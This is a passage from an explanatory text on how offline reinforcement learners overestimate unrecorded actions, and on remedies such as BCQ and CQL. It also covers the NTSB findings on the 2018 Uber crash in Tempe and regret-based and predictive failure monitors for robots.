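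Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a limit on this build-up. Let ζ_k be the total error after k rounds of updates and δ_k the error that round k adds. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)],

where E averages over the possible next situations. If every round adds an error of at most δ, the limit approaches δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99.

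In a neural network, δ can grow. Raising the value of one action tends to raise the values of similar actions, which may include the overestimated action that produced the target. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "vicious loop". Suppose a situation always leads back to itself and earns 0.01 each time, so its true value is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If the network always values some unrecorded action 10% above the recorded one, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 and adds 0.01. An estimate that starts at 1 is above 5,000 after 100 updates.

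### Learners that did worse than their own data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, first published in 2018, tested how much this matters. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard learning method of the time called DDPG. One DDPG agent acted in the simulator and produced the records. A second learned from those records without ever acting. They made the records in three ways:

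- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the researchers kept every step. This gave a large and varied data set.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time on the same records, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent produced a million steps of expert behaviour.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The researchers ran its policy to measure the rewards it actually received, and found that its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent result is the most informative because a large gap appeared in every trial even though the two agents used the same method and data. With expert records, the second agent overestimated the value of actions that the expert never took, so it soon began choosing them and failed to learn the task.

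*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. On expert Hopper data, a standard learner called SAC scored 0.7, while a network that simply copied the recorded actions scored 109.0. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SAC did better with data from random behaviour (30.5) than with expert data (−1.9). A plausible reason is that random behaviour covers more of the actions whose values the learner has to estimate.

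More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because records of slow descents don't show what happens in a fast one, however many there are. When Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained SAC on larger sets of expert records on HalfCheetah, its real returns stayed negative while its estimated values remained positive and very large.

### Why the error goes unnoticed

If the warehouse robot could act during training, it would try the fast descent, fall and record a 0. The estimate of 5 would drop, and later updates would lower the 4.95 and the values before it. Overestimates can even help an agent that explores, because they lead it to try actions it knows little about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes deliberate optimism as the standard strategy for such agents. It calls optimism counterproductive for agents that learn only from records, which can't collect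 the evidence that would correct their overestimates.

The training error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures the gap between Q and its target only on recorded moves. Once the move to the ramp has a value of 4.95, it matches its target and its training error is zero. The 5 belongs to an action with no record, so training never compares it with a target. Holding out some records for a final check doesn't help, because they also contain only slow descents.

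The simplest way for designers to estimate how well a new policy would have done on the old records is to use the learner's own value estimates, but these contain the error. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Over about 450 training runs, the learners' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate evaluation on the same records.

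That separate evaluation, called fitted Q-evaluation, trains a new value function for a finished policy. Its target uses the action the policy would take next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. This removes the maximisation, but if the policy chooses a fast descent, the evaluation must still estimate the value of that action.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that estimates the returns of robot policies from recorded camera images. On simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects, its estimates for ordinary trained policies were within 2% to 6% of the true returns. The researchers then added a policy that moved at random and never succeeded, so its true return was 0. The evaluator's estimates for this policy fell within or above the range for the trained policies. In one group of tasks, the correlation between estimated and true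 returns across policies dropped from 0.93 to 0.54.

The evaluator's estimates also become less accurate when the records contain only successes. When Deng and colleagues removed the trials of half-trained policies and kept only human demonstrations, the estimation error rose five- to tenfold, from 2.3% to 23.1% in one group. The remaining data contained almost no failures, so nearly every target came from a situation that ended well.

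Another method gives extra weight to recorded cases in which people did what the new policy would do, so it needs enough of those cases. In Rhee's main analysis, the reweighted records carried only as much information as 0.21% of the sample would, far below the 10% that Rhee requires.

Even an evaluation that handles unfamiliar actions well can be wrong if the recorded reward measures the wrong thing. Fitted Q-evaluation gave one of Rhee's policies a small but statistically significant advantage over the doctors (+0.0101, p = 0.0002). The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that each patient's initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to +0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). The subtraction may also have removed some real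 benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but even with that added back, the effect would be too small to matter to patients.

Old records are therefore most useful for comparing policies that behave much like the recorded ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that evaluations based on such records can help engineers select a policy but can't validate behaviour that the records don't support.

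### Staying close to recorded actions

One remedy is to take the maximum in the update target only over actions recorded for that situation. At the ramp, the only such action is the slow descent, so the target is 0.99, the correct value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a finite world without randomness, a learner with this restriction does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded situation, if the records contain complete runs.

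Real robots rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so the researchers built an approximate version called BCQ. It trains a network to generate actions like those in the records for a given situation. BCQ draws several candidates, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and BCQ takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. During training, two value networks score the candidates, and the target gives more weight to the lower score. The number of candidates and the size of the allowed adjustment determine how closely BCQ follows the records, from copying them (one candidate, no adjustment) to acting as an ordinary learner (many candidates, unlimited adjustment).

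BCQ matched or beat the agent that produced the data in every test, although plain copying did better on pure expert data. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, so it could separate good recorded actions from bad ones.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argued that BCQ stays too close to the data. If the recorded behaviour is nearly random, a policy that matches it will be nearly random too. Their method allows any action that appears reasonably often in the records, whatever its exact frequency.

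Gulcehre and colleagues do not use the maximum during training. Their target uses the next action in the record, so the learner estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and picks the action with the highest estimate only after training. The move to the ramp then has the correct value of 0.99, but at the top of the ramp the robot would still choose the fast descent if the network's estimate for it were 5. So they also train the network to rank recorded actions above the alternatives. They warn that this ranking can favour common actions over good ones, so they give more weight to records from successful runs.

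### Lowering the estimates of unfamiliar actions

Another remedy leaves every action available but makes the unfamiliar ones look worse. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, the method that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions).

Training to reduce this penalty pushes down the values of actions that the policy prefers and pushes up the values of recorded ones. The number α sets the strength. If the values are stored in a table instead of a network, each update gives

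Q = target − α × (π/β − 1),

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and β is the action's share of the records. An action that the policy favours more than the records do loses value. If β is zero, as for the fast descent, no target holds the estimate up, and the penalty lowers it until the policy stops choosing that action. When α is large enough, the average estimate for the policy's actions is at most the policy's true value.

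On Hopper data that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5, compared with 5.6 for SAC and 10.1 for copying.

However, the penalty also applies to rare actions that really are better. Suppose a single decision has two possible actions. The common one makes up 90% of the records and is worth 1, and the rare one makes up 10% and is worth 1.5. The learner has the exact value of each, and α is 0.1.

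| Policy | Takes the rare action | True value | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 10% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Has the highest penalised value | 32.5% | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Always takes the better action | 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The learner settles on the middle policy and gives up more than two thirds of the possible gain. The penalty depends on how rare an action is, so it applies to rare actions even when their estimates are correct. With more data, a smaller α can prevent overestimates, but someone still has to choose its value.

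A penalty can instead depend on how uncertain the estimate is. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two value networks and subtract half the difference between their estimates from the average. If the estimates for the fast descent are 5 and 1, the penalised value is 3 − 2 = 1. During training, the learner shifts its actions a limited distance towards actions with higher penalised values. But if both networks output 5, the penalty is zero. When Fujimoto and colleagues tried choosing the actions for which 4 or 10 networks gave the most similar estimates, the value estimates became stable, but the agent still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

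### How much caution is enough

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested a common method, TD3+BC, on nine simulated movement tasks while loosening the constraint that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. Its mean score fell from 66.6 with a tight constraint to 41.9 with a looser one and 19.3 with the loosest.

They then divided the same total freedom into four smaller steps, keeping the first policy close to the records and each later one close to the policy before it. The mean scores rose to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. The best result came from the middle range, so the tight constraint had been preventing real improvements. It is less clear why the steps help, because the average score was about the same when the researchers kept all the later policies close to the first one instead.

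*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that, in tasks with symmetries, mild but uneven pessimism can generalise worse than excessive pessimism that respects the symmetry. For example, a robot arm might reach for targets around a circle, where the same movement works in every direction after a rotation. If the records cover some directions better than others, a pessimistic learner lowers its value estimate for the same movement by different amounts in different directions. Pessimism that respects the symmetry would lower the estimate by the same amount in every direction.

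Designers who have only records can't easily find the right setting. Choi and colleagues scored each policy by running it in a simulator. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, notes that researchers in this field commonly choose settings the same way. Published scores may therefore depend on trials that a hospital or bus company could not safely run.

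The bus researchers also tried choosing settings from the records alone, using each learner's average value estimate at the end of training. These estimates were too low, the opposite of the usual error. Underestimation is safer than overestimation, but it makes policies hard to compare, because a low estimate can come from a bad policy or from a good one with a heavy penalty.

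## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

A self-driving car, unlike a system that learns only from old records, gets feedback on its choices within seconds, but by then it may be too late to correct the prediction. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

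The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

### The last six seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand of two through lanes, at just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on its left towards the kerb on its right. Radar detected her first, and later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

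| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
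| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

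The car slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

### How the software lost her direction of travel

The software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of the object's class and from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software usually predicted that a newly classified vehicle or bicycle would remain stationary. If the classification lasted a moment longer, the software used the lane goal and predicted that the pedestrian would travel north, alongside the car.

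The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, it therefore treated Herzberg as a stationary unknown object while she was walking towards the car's lane.

Based on the NTSB's measurements, a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions would have been enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead. She was about 10 feet from the median when radar first detected her. After 1.7 seconds, she was about 20 feet from the median and had just entered the left through lane, so she was moving at nearly 6 feet per second. The car was then 243 feet away and would reach her path in less than four seconds. At the same pace, she would walk another 21 feet or more in that time, across the rest of the left lane and into the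 middle of the car's lane. These distances are approximate.

The software predicted that the pedestrian would stand still. The error in that prediction grew from about seven inches after a tenth of a second to more than 20 feet after four seconds. An engineer who checked the predictions only a moment ahead would have found small errors.

A wrong prediction led the software to plan a harmful action 1.5 seconds before impact. It treated Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer to her right. That would have been sensible if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right, so the plan pointed the car towards where she was about to be. The software found 0.3 seconds later that the plan would no longer work.

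### The assumption about crosswalks

The software could recognise pedestrians, but only when they were near a crosswalk did it assign them an explicit goal of crossing the road. Elsewhere, it might still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so this fallback never applied.

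Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported for Bloomberg that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's account is less consistent. In one passage, it attributes the failure to classify the victim as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it describes identifying objects as hard for any such system and treats the missing crossing goal as a separate limitation that affected the predicted path. The second explanation fits the described design better, because the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere and lacked only the expectation that they would cross. On that reading, the missing goal contributed to the failure in combination with the lost tracking history. With a stable classification and a retained history, the software might have predicted her path even without a crossing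 goal.

Uber's staff knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered real jaywalkers during tests.

### One second without braking

Once the software predicted the collision, a decision rule determined whether the car would brake. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

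The car braked less in the worst emergencies than in moderately bad ones. It braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, without braking hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there and a driver behind might not stop in time. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an unfinished system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe, because this left very little protection when a hazard was real.

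The limits also determined how early the prediction had to be right. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so stopping from 45 mph takes about 140 feet. At full speed, the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have given the software time to stop the car within those limits. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 73 feet from Herzberg, based on the logged speeds, and it covered 61 of those feet during the delay.

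Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. If the software had started braking at once but stayed within its braking limits, a rough calculation puts the impact speed at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the estimate falls to 20 to 25 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Instant braking at that rate would have stopped it in about 68 feet, just short of her, although real brakes take a moment to respond.

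### The factory brakes that Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo XC90, which came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Volvo's system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

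Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, so it is an optimistic estimate. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard XC90. The car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

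Volvo's system would have been the kind of independent check that the power-grid agent needed. It had its own sensors and estimated the danger separately, so it did not depend on Uber's software reaching a stable classification of Herzberg.

### The operator as the last check

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. It alerted her when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could have intervened in time only if she had noticed Herzberg herself.

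She was watching her phone instead. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. She then looked up and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time.

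The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car was on a straight section of road for the last 3.9 seconds before impact, streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section would have stopped the car before the point of impact.

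But people are "very poor" at monitoring automation, according to NTSB's summary of the research. The studies it reviewed found that automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works, gets worse as failures become rarer. The operator had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to watch television, even though supervising the operator was not the second person's main task.

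Asking a person directly doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

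### No fault in the log

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It could raise alarms about problems like a faulty sensor or a failure to record data, and about 19 minutes before the crash it had alerted the operator that it was disengaging. But in the last six seconds, every component did what its designers had specified. The sensors detected an object, the classifier assigned it a class, and the planner avoided every predicted obstacle until the final moments. The operator therefore got no warning of the failure until an alert that came too late to be useful.

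The log recorded the object's class changing from vehicle to unknown to bicycle within a few seconds, a sign that the software had not identified it. Engineers could program a car to slow down when this happens. Uber's software instead discarded its evidence about where the object was going each time the class changed. A check that measured regret could have identified the few seconds that mattered.

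Uber's earlier test drives gave the designers little warning. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across the test fleet. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The designers couldn't learn from these records what would happen when someone crossed in front of a car whose software kept changing its classification of that person and whose operator was looking away.

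### What NTSB attributed to whom

NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It did not include the software's errors in that statement. In its findings, NTSB treated those errors as limitations to be expected in a system under development, and criticised Uber for not managing the risk they created. It also criticised the braking rule and the decision to disable Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions.

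In its statement, NTSB cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The company had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, though Beene and Levin quote its reply that it did have safety policies and procedures. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules, so the company knew of the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

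NTSB listed two further contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

NTSB's choice of the operator's inattention as the probable cause fits how Uber had divided the work, because the operator was the designated safeguard and an attentive one would probably have prevented the crash. It fits less well with NTSB's own evidence that people are bad at monitoring automation. A company that assigns a critical task to someone likely to fail at it has itself made a wrong prediction. Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, came close to this view in a separate statement, which called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and found complacency in Uber's management as well as in the operator.

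### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

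Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The company told investigators that this version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It said the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

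The result is plausible, since a straight-line prediction would have worked at about the same time. But Uber ran the test itself on a case it had already studied, and the software included other changes, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay at speeds up to 25 mph. It is unclear whether the same would hold at 45 mph, the speed at which the company had tested in Tempe.

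### A similar error in Las Vegas, 2025

Uber's software had predicted that a moving person would stand still or follow a lane. A later crash began with the opposite mistake, a prediction that a stopping car would keep moving. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi run by the American company Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, covers cases in which a car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep going. The robotaxi would then plan its path around that movement and be unable to respond in time when the other car stopped.

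Nobody was injured. Zoox paused its driverless service, identified the cause within three days and had updated all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles and software releases dating back to August 2024. Zoox entered "Not Applicable" on the form's line for warnings that might precede the defect.

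## Measuring which prediction errors changed a robot's decision

Most wrong predictions about traffic do no harm. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes three scenes in which a self-driving car mispredicts other vehicles' behavior. In the first, it predicts that some parked cars will turn, but this doesn't change how it drives. In the second, it predicts that a stranded truck will move off, and it ends up in a collision. In the third, it predicts that nearby cars will change lanes, and it drives inefficiently as a result.

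A monitor is a separate procedure that watches a system in use and raises an alarm. A monitor that responded to large prediction errors would flag all three scenes, and engineers would waste time on the first. The usual measure of prediction error, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the predicted and real positions of other road users. A scene can score badly because it contains many vehicles or because the software keeps predicting that one distant car will change lanes. Total error can also fail to reveal harmful mistakes, as it did in a simulated task in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), where an agent with a noisy estimate of one important fact ended up in a hazard in 35 of 240 runs.

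### Regret in hindsight

Nakamura and colleagues use regret to find the errors that mattered. Their method has four steps:

1. Record where the robot and everyone around it went.
2. For each moment when the robot chose an action, list the actions it could have taken. Score them all with the robot's own reward function, using what the others really did instead of what the robot predicted.
3. Subtract the score of the action it took from the best score on the list.
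4. Average the result over the scene, rank the scenes, and flag those at the top.

If h is what the others did, â is the action the robot took and R is the reward, then

regret = max over a of R(a, h) − R(â, h).

The prediction doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects regret only through the action it led to. As with the decision-relevant residual, errors that leave the choice unchanged don't affect regret. Regret also doesn't detect a badly designed reward, so a car that drives too fast because its builders gave safety too little weight has zero regret.

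In this invented version of the three scenes, the car can either drive on or brake. Its prediction of another vehicle's position is wrong by 4 metres in each scene.

| Scene | Action taken | Real reward for driving on | Real reward for braking | Regret | Probability version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | Drive on | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded truck | Drive on | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Nearby cars | Brake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 |

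A 3-point difference in plain regret may not mean the same thing on a motorway as at a junction. The last column addresses this weakness. In one of the researchers' simulations, a car changed lanes behind a stopped truck and crashed, with a regret of 11.4. In another, a car swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction, with a regret of 11.7. The swerve therefore scored as slightly worse than the crash on plain regret.

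The researchers' solution is to turn rewards into probabilities, so that actions with higher rewards become exponentially more likely:

P(a | h) = exp R(a, h) / sum over all actions b of exp R(b, h).

Regret is then the probability of the best action minus the probability of the action taken, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The crash has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve has a regret of 0.34.

This puts the two scenes in a more sensible order, even though the formula doesn't measure how bad the crash was. When the gap in reward is as large as 11, the action taken has almost no probability, so the score nearly equals the probability of the best action. That probability is high when one action stands out and low when several are about equally good, so a serious failure can get a low score. For example, a car that crashed despite having four equally safe alternatives could score at most 0.25.

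Its clearer advantage is that it works for planners that have no reward function. Some planners learn from examples to generate likely movements for the robot and nearby people together. Engineers can draw many samples from such a planner to estimate how probable the robot's path was, given where the people really went. The path gets high regret if the planner would rarely combine it with those movements.

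### Ninety-six simulated drives

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on 96 simulated 20-second drives that started from recorded traffic situations. They flagged the 20 drives with the highest regret. Only 35% of these were also among the 20 with the largest displacement errors. Plain regret and the probability version had 19 of their 20 flagged drives in common, so the conversion changed little in practice. In the one drive that only the probability version flagged, the car drove through stopped traffic.

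They also tried an earlier detector designed to catch only harmful prediction failures. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes this detector, which raises an alarm when a car's reward is unusually low compared with the rewards the car predicted. It flagged all 96 drives. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that every predicted reward was far off. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the action taken with real alternatives instead of with the robot's expectations.

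In the hardware test, a small wheeled robot whose planner had no reward function had to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. Regret was 0.078 when the robot predicted the person's path correctly, 0.053 when it predicted wrongly but still reached its goal, and 0.307 when a wrong prediction led to a collision. These are three illustrative runs, too few to give an error rate.

### Retraining on the flagged scenes

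Flagged scenes can also serve as training data. The researchers set aside 20 drives for testing, including three with high regret, and retrained the prediction model on different selections from the other 76. The table shows the results on the three high-regret test drives.

| Drives used for retraining | Displacement error | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 | 0.034 |
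| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret drives cut collision cost by 65%, while retraining on the same number of random drives cut it by a third. But the random drives reduced regret just as much, so selecting drives by regret had no advantage in reducing regret itself. With only three test drives, either result could be due to chance.

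The high-regret selection gave almost the same displacement error as using all the data, but three times the collision cost. Nakamura and colleagues call the selection competitive with using all the data, which is true only of displacement error.

They also found a flaw in the original training procedure. It penalised the model for predicting that another vehicle would collide with the robot, presumably because such predictions are usually wrong. Many of the flagged drives contained such collisions, so the penalty discouraged the model from learning from them. In a single run of each version, the collision cost rose by 34% when the researchers kept all the original penalties during retraining and fell by 31% when they removed only the collision penalty.

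### The limits of hindsight

Regret depends on what the others really did, so engineers can calculate it only afterwards. It couldn't have prevented the Tempe crash.

The ranking also has no natural cut-off, so engineers have to decide how many scenes to examine. A rule that flags the worst fifth of scenes will flag that many whether the robot drove well or badly. The recalculation also depends on an accurate log. If the sensors never detected a pedestrian, the recalculation will leave the pedestrian out, and the action that hit them may appear to have been the best choice.

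The method also keeps everyone else's movements fixed. If the car had braked, the driver behind might have braked too, but the recalculation has that driver continue as recorded. A learned model could simulate the reaction instead. However, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that current driving models use only what happened before the decision. They produce a plausible future for the alternative action, which may differ from what would have happened on that occasion with those drivers.

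Models are better at finding a command that would have worked when they use the recorded outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tested models on questions such as which heading would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it had just met. A model that used the observed outcome found a successful command in 35% to 69% of simulated events, compared with 9% to 25% for an ordinary predictor. A planner that had the simulator's exact physics but not the outcome succeeded in only 14% to 23%, because it lacked information about the disturbance. The model that used the outcome still failed in at least three out of ten events, so regret scores based on it would be unreliable.

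### Estimating the risk before the robot moves

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can raise an alarm before a robot carries out an action. It works with robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of movements. The researchers train it in two stages on recorded attempts labeled only as successes or failures.

The first stage is to train a detector that compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers and computes a risk score from it. The target score is 0 throughout a successful attempt. In a failed attempt, it rises steadily from 0 to 1, because the labels don't show when the attempt went wrong.

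In the second stage, they freeze the detector and train a predictor, which uses the current images and the proposed movements to predict the compressed images up to ten control steps ahead. The detector's final layer then computes a risk score for this prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the future score crosses a threshold, which the researchers set using separate successful attempts.

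The future score helps when the scene still looks normal. In one simulated failure, the gripper rotated too far while grasping an object. The detector's score stayed below its threshold, but the predictor raised an alarm. The researchers also tested the predictor with movements from a different attempt at the same task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag, fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The predictor therefore used the proposed movements as well as the images.

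ReAP scores only the action the controller proposes, so it estimates risk, not regret. A high score doesn't mean a better action was available.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with eight other monitors. Some check for inconsistency in the controller's proposed actions, some for situations unlike those in successful attempts, and some for signs of failure in the controller's internal activity. On the main measure, early alarms increase a monitor's score and false alarms reduce it, and a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. ReAP scored highest in all four simulated settings, with scores between 0.65 and 0.78, 3% to 13% above the best competitor. In three of the four settings, at least one competitor had higher balanced accuracy, which ignores timing. ReAP's main advantage is therefore combining reasonable accuracy with earlier warnings.

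On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 test attempts per task. ReAP added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the controller needed to propose an action. But the researchers only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures stopping it would have prevented.

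*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) let a similar monitor cancel a grasp before the gripper closed. In 50 live attempts at each of four tasks, the monitor identified between 76% and 100% of the bad grasps. It also rejected 8% of the good grasps on cups and 25% of those on boxes. The paper did not measure whether the robot recovered and completed the task after a cancelled grasp.

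### Blind spots that a monitor shares with the robot

ReAP doesn't use the controller's internal activity, so an error there can't directly suppress an alarm. But the monitor uses the same cameras as the controller and is trained on that controller's past attempts. If the cameras can't show that a plate is slippery, neither system has that information. The monitor may also miss kinds of failure that never occurred in the recorded attempts.

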